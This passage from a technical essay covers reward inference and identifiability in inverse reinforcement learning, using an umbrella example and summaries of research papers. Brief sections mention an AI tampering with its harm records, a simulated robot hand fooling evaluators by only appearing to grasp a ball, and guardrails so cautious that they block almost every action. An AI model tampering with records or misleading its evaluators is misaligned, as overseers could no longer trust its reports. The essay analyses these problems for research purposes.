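Suppose the observer records 100 rainy mornings and the person takes the umbrella on 95 of them. This practically rules out reading 2 and lowers the probability of reading 3 from 0.25 to about 0.07. A long record in which the person takes the umbrella on 95.3% of rainy mornings rules out reading 3 too. Readings 1 and 4 remain at their old odds of 8 to 1, which gives them probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11. The experiment has greatly improved the forecast for wet days, but has also more than doubled the probability that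 the person enjoys getting wet, only because two of the other readings have been ruled out.

Beyond the original four, other explanations still fit both records. One has *b* = 1, *q* = 0.2, *L* = 2.5 and *c* = −0.5, and describes someone who rather likes carrying an umbrella. Mornings that are certain to stay dry would test it, because it predicts an umbrella on 62.2% of them and reading 1 predicts 26.9%. If the person's consistency and the burden of carrying are the same in all weathers, the three kinds of morning give three equations:

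*b*(*qL* − *c*) = 1, *b*(*L* − *c*) = 3, −*bc* = −1

The solution is *bL* = 4, *bc* = 1 and *q* = 0.5. Belief and the ratio of the two dislikes are now identifiable, and only the size and sign of *b* remain unknown. Further changes to the weather or the umbrella cannot determine the sign, because readings 1 and 4 predict the same behaviour under every such change.

### Three classes of question

Questions about the person therefore fall into three classes. All the readings agree about tomorrow's choice if nothing changes, so a forecaster can predict it without knowing which reading is right. They disagree about what the person would choose on a rainy morning, but a new experiment would settle that. They also disagree about whether a lift in the rain would do the person any good, which no evidence from behaviour would settle.

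Observers can easily mistake an unanswerable question for one that an experiment could answer. Suppose somebody offers the person a lift when they are out in the rain without an umbrella. In reading 1 the lift spares them a loss of 4, so they accept 98.2% of the time. In reading 4 it deprives them of a pleasure worth 4, but they usually choose what they like less, so they accept equally often. The observer can confidently predict that the person will accept. But to treat acceptance as proof that the lift makes the person better off, the observer must also assume that people usually choose what they prefer.

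### Changes that economists can predict

Economists call a prediction about changed conditions a *counterfactual*. They often need one for a policy that nobody has tried. Since several reward functions fit their data, the prediction may depend on which one they choose.

Reward functions that explain the same behaviour equally well can make different predictions when a change affects what actions lead to. As Rawat and Rust explain, potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only under the original transition probabilities. They cite Fu and colleagues (2018), who trained a simulated four-legged ant with a method whose inferred reward absorbs the dynamics of the training environment. The ant failed completely once two of its legs were disabled. A method designed to separate the shaping term from the reward allowed the ant to develop a new crawling gait. However, the proof that this separation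 works requires deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give an exact condition for when a counterfactual is identifiable. They assume that the discount factor, the amount of noise in people's choices and the transition probabilities are all known. They then write the rewards of every other action in terms of the rewards of one reference action. In the cold example, with leaving the umbrella at home as the reference, this gives

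r(well, take) = 0.5·r(well, leave) + 0.5·r(ill, leave) + 1

r(ill, take) = −0.5·r(well, leave) + 1.5·r(ill, leave) + 1

The 1 at the end of each line is the log odds of taking the umbrella, which the observer knows. The other coefficients come from the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The two rewards for leaving the umbrella can take any values and still fit the record. A prediction is identifiable if it is the same for all such values.

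Suppose a fee lowers the reward for taking the umbrella by 1. The final term in each equation falls from 1 to 0, so the person takes the umbrella half the time whatever the free rewards are. With the vaccine, however, the log odds of taking the umbrella when well are r(well, take) − r(well, leave). By the first equation, this equals 0.5·[r(ill, leave) − r(well, leave)] + 1, which can take any value depending on the free rewards.

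The table shows how often the three people from the cold example would take the umbrella after various changes.

| Change | Dislikes colds | Indifferent to colds | Enjoys colds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Reward for carrying falls by 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All rewards double | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Burden or pleasure of carrying halves | 81.8% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Vaccine prevents colds | 26.9% | 73.1% | 95.3% |

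Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If a change affects only the rewards, its effect on behaviour is identifiable under all transition probabilities only if it adds amounts specified in advance, rescales every reward by the same factor, or shifts them all by the same constant. The effect of removing an option is also identifiable, as long as the states and transitions stay the same. The effect of changing one action's reward by a percentage usually is not, because it depends on the size of the original reward, which is unknown. Amounts specified in advance must also be in the model's own units, which is the difficulty with the brick.

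In the paper's simulated example of firms entering and leaving a market, an analyst who wrongly sets the firms' fixed costs to zero overestimates their profits. The model then needs high entry costs to explain why more firms don't enter, and high resale values for equipment to explain why firms leave. This model fits the firms' past behaviour perfectly. But it greatly overestimates the size of a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs, and so predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it.

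The problem also arises with real data. Paul Scott (2013) set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero in a model of American farmland, because there was little guidance on their values. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land resale prices to measure how much each state of a field is worth to its owner, and with these data they rejected the zeros. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted different responses, some even in opposite directions, to an increase in the cost of replanting crops, which resembles a fertiliser tax. The fit to past behaviour could not show which of these predictions the false assumption would affect.

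An unidentifiable prediction may still have useful bounds. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show how to calculate the tightest bounds that the data and assumptions allow, which form an interval when the outcome is a single number. In the vaccine case, suppose we know only that the person's dislike of colds, *k*, is between −4 and 4. The share of mornings with an umbrella could then be from 26.9% to 95.3%. This range is too wide for most purposes, but reporting it is more honest than picking one reward function and reporting only its forecast.

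### Comparing what is good for the person

Some questions about welfare have identifiable answers even when the reward function is not identifiable. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) prove that all reward functions that fit a person's behaviour give the same difference in total discounted reward between two policies, provided that the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it cancels when we subtract one value from the other.

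We can check this by comparing someone who always carries the umbrella with someone who never does. Both start well, and we take the rewards from the earlier table of three people.

| Person | Always minus never, original world | With the vaccine | With a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes colds | 2 | −2 | 26 |
| Indifferent to colds | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Enjoys colds | 2 | 6 | −6 |

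In the original world, carrying is worth 2 more than not carrying for all three people, even though they carry for opposite reasons. The log of the observed policy describes no one's motives well, but used as a reward it gives the same difference. Its rewards of −0.31 for taking and −1.31 for leaving are worth −0.63 and −2.63 over a lifetime. An adviser who wants to know whether the habit serves the person can therefore use the log policy in place of the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* contains essentially the same theorem, and calls for exact recovery of the reward only when the dynamics or discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself.

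Van der Laan and colleagues also cover the removal of an option, such as a treatment that a hospital stops offering. The observed policy is enough to determine how the person would choose among the remaining options and how much they would gain or lose compared with their present behaviour.

Someone who can predict behaviour may still be unable to judge welfare. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that a change in welfare can be unidentifiable even when the change in behaviour is identifiable. Doubling every reward in the cold example shows this. All three people would then take the umbrella on 88.1% of mornings, but if a healthy morning without the umbrella has a reward of 0, the value of being ill would fall from −5.37 to −11.75 for the person who dislikes colds and rise from 10.63 to 20.25 for the person who enjoys them.

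These theorems remove the ambiguity of shaping from some questions, but they all assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. If we reverse both the decision procedure and the rewards, the difference of 2 in favour of carrying becomes a difference of 2 against it.

### When the agent's world model is unknown

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer who knows what an AI agent wants, but not what it believes, could predict its behaviour in conditions new to the agent. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world, which may be wrong, and always takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer sees this utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and knows the outcomes of every possible decision in the training environment. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning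 that it has correct beliefs about what each decision does in that environment.

A grounded agent's decisions are predictable in the environment where it trained. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer can still rule out any decision when someone intervenes to fix one of the variables. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients naturally had blood pressure at a particular level, and among them treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. A second drug will now put every patient at that level.

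The training data don't show whether treatment 1, which looks better, would still be better once the drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60% of patients. The patients who had that level naturally may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on all the training data. In one, after the intervention, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An AI with the first model prescribes treatment 1, and an AI with the second prescribes treatment 0.

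To find the limit on what the agent might believe, assume the worst about the patients for whom there are no data, so that treatment 1 fails for all of them and treatment 0 works for all of them. When the agent knows nothing about the individual patient, the smallest advantage it could attribute to treatment 1 is

P₁(*z*, success) + P₀(*z*, failure) − 1

Here *z* is the level that the intervention imposes, and each term is the share of all training patients who had that level naturally and the stated result under the treatment. In the example, the calculation gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. For treatment 0, it gives 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If one had been positive, the observer could have ruled out the other treatment. By the same theorem, whenever no such number is positive, there are models that fit the data and recommend different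 decisions, so better analysis of the same data wouldn't help.

If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, each of the first two terms in the formula is at most the share of patients who had the level naturally, so their sum can exceed 1 only if that share is above one half. With a share of 40%, no pattern of successes could have made the medical AI predictable. If the share were 90% and the success rates were the same, the bound would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

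Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the agent's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the bound of −0.4 falls to about −0.55. If the agent pursues a proxy that registers success in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment really works, the bound falls to −0.64. If nothing connects the agent's utility to the one the observer recorded, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and so excludes nothing. The same happens if the agent learns that some mechanism has changed but not how. Data from several environments tighten the bounds.

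Some of an agent's beliefs remain almost entirely hidden. One example is whether the agent thinks a decision would have been equally good for a patient who belonged to a different group. The agent's behaviour is always compatible with the belief that it would have been equally good, and with a range of other beliefs whose width is 1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. An observer therefore can't tell from outcomes alone whether the agent considers its decisions fair in this sense.

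Bellot and colleagues' results are pessimistic even though they assume the observer knows a lot. Few people have accurate beliefs about the effects of everything they might do, and nobody has a record of their utility. On the other hand, the bounds allow for every causal model that fits, however contrived, and an observer with a sensible prior over models could often make a useful forecast.

### Averaging or guarding against the worst

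Suppose a helper has to decide how often the vaccinated person should carry an umbrella and cannot run any more experiments. According to the table of policy values, always carrying loses 2 if the person dislikes colds. Never carrying loses 2 if they are indifferent to colds and 6 if they enjoy them. The helper assigns a probability of 0.80 to the person disliking colds, 0.15 to their being indifferent and 0.05 to their enjoying them.

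Averaged over the posterior, never carrying has an expected loss of 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 0.6, compared with 0.80 × 2 = 1.6 for always carrying. Never carrying is therefore the best choice if the helper's prior is right.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a rule that needs no such probabilities. They observe that most existing methods treat an arbitrary reward function that fits as the true one, without estimating the possible loss if it is wrong. Their rule considers every reward function that fits and minimises the largest possible loss. For the vaccinated person, the best policy under this rule is to carry the umbrella on 75% of mornings. That loses 1.5 if they dislike or enjoy colds and 0.5 if they are indifferent. But under the helper's probabilities, guarding against the unlikely case in this way gives an expected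 loss of 1.35, more than twice that of never carrying the umbrella.

Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss under the best policy the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. It is 1.5 with the vaccine and 0 in the original world, because there always carrying is best for all three people. The record and the set of reward functions that fit it are the same in both cases, so whether the ambiguity matters depends on the helper's task. A large value is a reason to collect more data before acting, or to accept a weaker guarantee.

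Guarding against the worst case doesn't require weighing the candidates, but it still requires choosing which ones to include. If the helper rules out that anyone might enjoy a cold, the recommended share falls from 75% to 50%. If the candidates include readings 1 and 4 of the original example, the rule recommends tossing a coin to decide about the umbrella, as the regret bound implied. The rule can also produce odd results when the task is to report a reward function instead of choosing a policy. Lazzati and Metelli show that the safest report may be a reward function that doesn't fit the data. In the original example, the midpoint between reading 1 (*L* = 4, *c* = 1) and reading 4 (*L* = −4, *c* = −1) is *L* = 0 and *c* = 0, which describes a person who cares about nothing.

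### Bounding the probability of harm

A third approach only blocks actions that might be dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' risk estimates could understate the danger, whereas using the highest estimate would always be safe. Since some theories are more plausible than others, Bengio and colleagues look for a theory that is plausible and also predicts a high risk of harm.

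Their simplest version multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. They prove that with enough independent observations, the probability of harm predicted by this theory is at least as high as the true probability. The proof relies on the posterior converging to the true theory, so it requires that no two theories predict the same data.

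Readings 1 and 4 violate that condition. Suppose a lift makes the person late 20% of the time. Lateness is the only harm in reading 1, but in reading 4 the lift is always harmful because it ends an enjoyable walk in the rain. If the posteriors are 0.89 and 0.11, multiplying each by its reading's probability of harm gives 0.18 and 0.11. The rule therefore selects reading 1 and gives a risk of 20%. If reading 4 is true, the risk is 100%, and more data will not correct the estimate.

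A second version does not require distinct theories or independent observations. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. It then reports the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the probability that the true theory never leaves the set is at least 1 − δ. Suppose a person fits reading 4, which has a prior of 0.05. To protect that person with 90% confidence, α must be below 0.005. The set then includes reading 4, and the reported risk of the lift is 100%.

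Bengio and colleagues discuss two theories with the same structure. A variable represents whether harm has occurred in one theory and whether somebody has recorded harm in the other. While the recording system works, the two theories make identical predictions, so observations don't change their prior odds. A sufficiently small α keeps both in the set, so a system that counts tampering with the records as harm could avoid tampering without first seeing it happen.

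The drawback is that this caution may never end. Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten options, which explodes if a payout is too high. With a small α, the second version blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the posterior, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. They list limiting excessive caution as an open problem.

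In that test the system could learn a good deal about the machine by playing it, but observing the person doesn't help it rule out the reversal. If making the person take the umbrella harms them in reading 4 and making them leave it harms them in reading 1, a guardrail that counts both readings will block both actions, however many mornings the system observes. To let the helper act, somebody has to judge that reading 4 is too implausible to count, and that judgement can't come from the person's behaviour.

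## Assumptions and further evidence that narrow the explanations

Few people would seriously believe that their neighbour loves getting wet and carries an umbrella by mistake. The neighbour's umbrella habit is no evidence against this explanation, so people must reject it because of their assumptions about people or some other kind of evidence.

### Noisy rationality

The most common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In the umbrella model, this means *b* is positive, which rules out reading 4 and every other fully reversed account.

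The assumption of noisy rationality allows for mistakes, but serious mistakes have to be rarer than minor ones, so systematic mistakes violate it. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person can depart from the standard models before an observer draws faulty conclusions. According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, their analysis implies that an observer who assumes noisy rationality is sure to find the best policies only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Someone who buys a doughnut every time they pass the shop, and always regrets it, fails this condition, and each purchase makes the observer more confident that the person wants doughnuts. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a machine that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes, when they buy the products, that they really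 like them.

### Inferring biases and preferences together

An observer can include particular biases in the model and infer their strength along with the preferences, instead of treating every mistake as noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. One of their examples is a person who sets out for a vegetarian café and has to pass a doughnut shop on the way.

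In a version with invented numbers, a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at the café is worth 24. The person divides the value of anything *d* minutes away by 1 + *d*, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. The doughnut shop is 3 minutes away. The café is 6 minutes away by a street that passes the shop, or 8 minutes by a street that avoids it.

| Where the person is | Doughnut | Café, short street | Café, long street |
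|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| At the doughnut shop's door | 10 | 6 | – |

At home the person prefers the café. Someone who doesn't foresee the temptation takes the short street and ends up with a doughnut. Someone who does foresee it takes the long street, because the doughnut is worth only 2.5 when valued from home. An observer who assumes noisy rationality would conclude that the first person prefers doughnuts and that the second made a mistake or enjoys the longer walk. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both choices with the same tastes.

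An observer can't tell a tempted café-goer from a doughnut lover by a single trip to the doughnut shop. The observer needs a second situation, such as booking a meal from home, when the café-goer would choose the café. Even then, the observer has to assume that the 24 and the 10 represent the person's preferences and that the discounting is a bias. A rival model could treat the discounting as part of what the person wants, so that they want the café when at home and the doughnut when at the shop door. Both models predict the same trips and bookings, but they have different implications for whether a friend should steer the person down the long street.

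*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that irrational behaviour sometimes makes rewards easier to infer, if the observer knows how the person is irrational. But the assumed list of biases has to be right, and psychologists have described hundreds. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods of this kind also assume the person's policy never changes. Yet people learn. Someone new to a rainy town, for example, may carry an umbrella for a month before learning which clouds bring rain. The paper therefore infers rewards from people who are still learning, without assuming that they are noisily optimal.

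Shah and colleagues let a neural network learn the decision procedure so that they did not have to list biases. This recovered useful rewards only when the network began as an imitation of a perfect planner. Training then changes the network to improve its predictions, but reversing both the procedure and the rewards does not improve them, so training creates no pressure to correct rewards that start out reversed. If the agents had been perverse, the same starting point would probably have led to reversed rewards and an excellent fit.

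### The principle of charity

Philosophers met the same problem when they asked how anyone could interpret a stranger. Donald Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974) each published a paper called *Radical Interpretation*, and both relied on a *principle of charity*. In Davidson's version, we should interpret a speaker so that we consider most of their beliefs true. Lewis imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis's version requires us to interpret Karl as broadly rational, with roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had in his place.

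Both parts of Lewis's requirement are needed. The person who is certain it will stay dry and takes an umbrella because they like having it with them is perfectly rational in the decision theorist's sense, since their choices maximise expected utility. We have reason to doubt this reading because someone who has seen the same clouds would expect some rain, and few people like having an umbrella with them for its own sake. *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, 2021) argues that the theorems of decision theory don't rule out bizarre interpretations like this one. Lewis had accepted something similar in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), where he says that we can scramble any assignment of beliefs and desires that fits behaviour into a perverse one that fits equally well, so we also need a presumption in favour of reasonable contents.

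A defender of decision theory could reply that reading 4 contradicts itself. On one common view, to want something is to be in a state that tends to make you bring it about, given what you believe. Someone who reliably stays dry would then want to stay dry by definition. This settles the sign of the desire in the umbrella case, and I think most people would accept it there. It helps less with the doughnut, which the person reliably buys but might sincerely say they don't want.

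Charitable interpretation fails for people who really are unusual, such as the person in the cold example who distrusts the vaccine. A charitable interpreter would assume that this person trusts the vaccine and so misread their tastes.

### Why people agree about one another's motives

*Supervised Reward Inference* cites Evans and colleagues as evidence that people have little trouble recognising and allowing for each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to normative assumptions that people share and can't have learned from behaviour alone. These assumptions cover which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

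The assumptions plausibly come from people knowing their own desires directly and expecting others to be similar. But that similarity is itself an assumption, which other people's behaviour can't confirm.

The agreement is also incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine that learned its normative assumptions from human judgements would therefore have to choose whose judgements to use, and whether to use those made before or after people heard a particular argument.

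### When the assumed choice model is slightly wrong

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that psychology can make models of human choice more accurate but never free of error, so it matters whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward function.

In simulations, *Human irrationality* found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one grid, a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a reward at the bottom because the better reward at the top is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes the person considered both rewards will conclude that the bottom one is nearly as good.

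Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are exactly reversed. They prove that if either the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, some reward functions lead to an error of at least 0.5.

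This can happen in the cold example if the true discount factor is 0.5 but the observer assumes 0.51. The observer knows that *b* = 1 and that a cold reduces reward by *k*, and sees the person take the umbrella on 73.1% of mornings. They infer the burden of carrying it, *c*, from 0.51*k* − *c* = 1, when the true equation is 0.5*k* − *c* = 1. A helper then uses the inferred rewards and the person's true discount factor to compare always carrying the umbrella with never carrying it.

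| Cost of a cold, *k* | True burden, *c* | Inferred burden | True gain from always carrying | Gain under inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.04 | 2 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 49 | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 400 | 199 | 203 | 2 | −6 |

In the last row, the inferred rewards rank the policies in the reverse of the correct order. The observer would make the same mistake with the right discount factor if they assumed that umbrellas always prevent colds, when the person knows that they work 98% of the time. An error of 0.001 in the discount factor would be enough to cause this mistake if a cold reduced the person's reward by more than 1,000.

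The first row is harmless, though. The reversal requires two very large quantities that almost cancel, as when someone intensely hates both colds and umbrellas and is nearly indifferent between them. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every possible reward function, including ones like this, and they note that restricting the set of rewards might avoid the problem. But estimates of how much people discount the future vary by far more than 0.01, so even moderate stakes can produce a reversal.

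Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the policy itself. Under noisy rationality, someone who takes an umbrella on 51% of mornings prefers taking it, and someone who takes it on 49% prefers leaving it. A tiny error in the model, or a short record, can therefore reverse the inferred preference. While conditions stay the same, the resulting bad advice would do the person little harm, because with *b* = 1 the two options differ in value by only 0.04.

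Some errors do no harm. If the observer assumes the wrong positive *b*, the inferred rewards are too large or too small but still rank all policies correctly. In general, Skalse and Abate prove that inference with a softmax model is robust to an error only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward function. Villin and colleagues assume an error of this kind to allow for imperfect experts, supposing that one nearby reward function explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. This would generally be false if the observer had the wrong discount factor for the expert.

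### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they too begin with a bad case. Someone choosing a point on a scale from 0 to 1 generally wants a low one, but has an odd tendency to choose points in an extremely narrow band around 1. The band is so narrow that the person's policy is almost identical to the one the observer assumes. If the single recorded choice falls inside the band, the observer concludes that the person wants a high point.

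Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived. They prove that under certain conditions the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

(2/*m*) × the average divergence between the assumed and actual policies

The divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The main condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere, and *m* is its minimum curvature. Under this condition, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

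Ordinary behaviour can break this condition. Suppose someone forgets their umbrella on 5% of the mornings when they mean to take it. The probability of leaving it then never falls below 5%, however much they want it, so the curve for leaving flattens instead of continuing to bend down. If taking the umbrella is better by 1, they take it on 69.5% of mornings, and an observer who doesn't allow for forgetting infers a difference of 0.82. If taking it is better by 6, they take it on 94.8% of mornings, and the observer infers only 2.9. Forgetfulness makes the strongest preferences look much weaker, but it doesn't reverse them.

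Hong and colleagues also tested their claim on people. Ten players landed a simulated spacecraft and often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then tried to infer the position of the landing pad using models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. Their inferences were more accurate when the model behaved more like the players.

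This is encouraging, but the players' goal was a single number that the researchers already knew, and the theory assumes that only one reward function fits best. The two papers also disagree less than they seem to, because Hong and colleagues' limit on the effect of a wrong discount factor grows with the largest reward. For the table above, the limit on divergence is 0.8 when the penalty for a cold is 4 and 98 when it is 400, so it guarantees very little in the case where the ranking reverses.

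### Tasks with known rewards

An observer could also learn how people pursue goals by watching them when the goal is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* uses examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it to train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, so nobody has to specify a decision procedure.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only gestured towards the goal and never touched the object. A policy trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true rewards, while methods that imitated the gestures made no progress. In another test, the arm reached for the wrong place, and in the most extreme version it reached for the mirror image of the goal. An observer who assumed rationality would have inferred the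 wrong goal every time. The network did well on this small version of the reversal problem because it had learned from labelled examples, where the rewards were known, that the demonstrations were mirrored.

Reward labels solve the problem only if they are right. Researchers can set the rewards in a simulation, but in a laboratory they can only pay people and assume that they want the money. Hardly anyone would believe the reversed account, in which participants dislike money and collect it by mistake. The method therefore replaces a doubtful assumption about umbrellas with the safe assumption that people want money. It must also assume that people try to stay dry in the same way as they try to earn money, because its guarantee covers only new behaviour drawn from the same distribution as the training examples.

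Hard tasks require large amounts of data. When the demonstrations circled around a wrong position, performance on the pick-and-place task fell from 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task to 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 states per task. If two kinds of person behave identically but have different rewards, the network is guaranteed to converge only to the average of their rewards, which may not describe either kind of person.

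Cases with known answers are also the best test of other methods. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews models that infer what travellers want from the routes they take. It argues that testing a model on unseen journeys measures only how well it predicts, and that researchers need interventions, such as a new toll or a road closure, or simulated travellers whose preferences they chose, to find out whether the model has recovered preferences. The review finds that evidence from actual interventions is still limited.

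### Demonstrators of different skill

Observing several imperfect people can reveal more about their shared reward function than observing one, even if none of them is good at the task. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume a known upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy, and keep only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding more people can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it.

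In the umbrella example, reading 1 means the person loses 1 on the 26.9% of mornings when they leave the umbrella at home, an average loss of 0.27. Under reading 4, they lose 1 on the other 73.1%, an average of 0.73. A limit of 0.5 therefore excludes reading 4 and keeps reading 1. But setting the limit at 0.5 assumes that the person is fairly competent, which the record of mornings does not justify. If reading 4 were true, data from more people would never bring it back. The all-zero reward also satisfies every limit, so Kim and colleagues select the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be worse.

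The method works well when it is given the correct limits. In one test, 20 simulated travellers crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each traveller knew only one of them. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred rewards. The shortfall dropped from 0.39 with one traveller to 0.04 with all 20. For a standard method based on noisy rationality, it barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.55. The standard method treats the most common routes as the most desirable, although most travellers took them only because they didn't know the shortcuts.

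Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. This can reveal that the limits contradict each other, but limits based on a false assumption of competence may still be consistent.

### What evaluators believe

People also reveal their values when they rate what others do, but their ratings depend on what they think happened. In one well-known case, human evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating this as approval of grasping the ball, because that is what the evaluators believed the hand had done.

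One approach describes each course of events by its features and assumes that the evaluator adds up a fixed value for each feature they believe is present. Suppose a robot walks a child to school, and a parent gives −4 for a soaking and −1 for the burden of carrying an umbrella. The parent sees only whether the robot took an umbrella, and believes that children with umbrellas always stay dry and children without them always get soaked. The parent therefore gives −1 with an umbrella and −4 without. One day the umbrella is broken and the child gets soaked, but the parent doesn't know and still gives −1. A learner that ignores the parent's beliefs would conclude that getting soaked under an umbrella is fairly harmless. A learner that is given those beliefs can infer that the parent would have given −5 if they had known about the soaking.

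This works because the parent's beliefs separate the two features. If the parent thought soakings and umbrellas always went together, the ratings would be −5 when both occurred and 0 when neither did. Those ratings also fit a parent who gives −6 for a soaking and +1 for an umbrella. In general, the remaining ambiguity consists of all changes to the feature values that leave every rating the same but alter the value of something that could really happen. Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains if the true features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes are present in various observations.

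The theorem resolves the ambiguity completely, but it assumes that the learner knows the evaluator's features and beliefs, and that ratings increase with value. Without the last assumption, an evaluator with the opposite values who gave high marks to whatever they disliked would produce the same ratings. Lang and Forré also show that the learner can use a broader model in place of the exact beliefs, as long as it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI system, but leave testing this to future work.

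### What people say they want and believe

Asking the person whether they like getting wet can provide strong evidence. Their answer is still behaviour, though, and a complete policy already includes what they would say in reply to every question.

Suppose the odds of reading 1 to reading 4 are 8 to 1, as before, and the person says they hate the rain. In reading 1, they would say this 90% of the time. In reading 4, they would say it only 5% of the time if they are perverse about umbrellas but honest about their tastes, and 90% of the time if they are perverse in conversation as well. If the observer thinks honesty nine times as likely as perversity in conversation, this one answer raises the odds for reading 1 to about 53 to 1. Further answers to similar questions would raise them towards 80 to 1 but never beyond, because those are the prior odds of reading 1 against someone who is perverse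 in both ways, and the answers can't distinguish the two.

Asking people helps to the extent that the observer trusts their answers. For most everyday purposes it helps a great deal, and it can supply information that choices leave out. Mr Smith's wife can't work out from his bets what he thinks of her chances, but she can ask him. If she offered to pay him for an accurate forecast, his answer would be another bet, with the same ambiguity as the others.

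People are also unsure what they want, and the wording of a question can change their answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions, and argue that we therefore can't simply adopt a person's own account of where they are irrational. A person who says at breakfast that they want to eat less sugar, and in the shop that they deserve a doughnut, has given two sincere reports. An observer has to decide which to believe, and choosing the calmer one requires another normative assumption.

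### Response times

How long people take to choose can separate explanations that their choices cannot. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model in psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence for each option until the total for one is far enough ahead. A larger difference in value makes the total drift faster, and a more cautious person waits for a larger lead. If *v* is the drift and *a* is the required lead, then with a standard amount of noise

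P(take) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*)) and average time = (*a*/*v*) · tanh(*av*)

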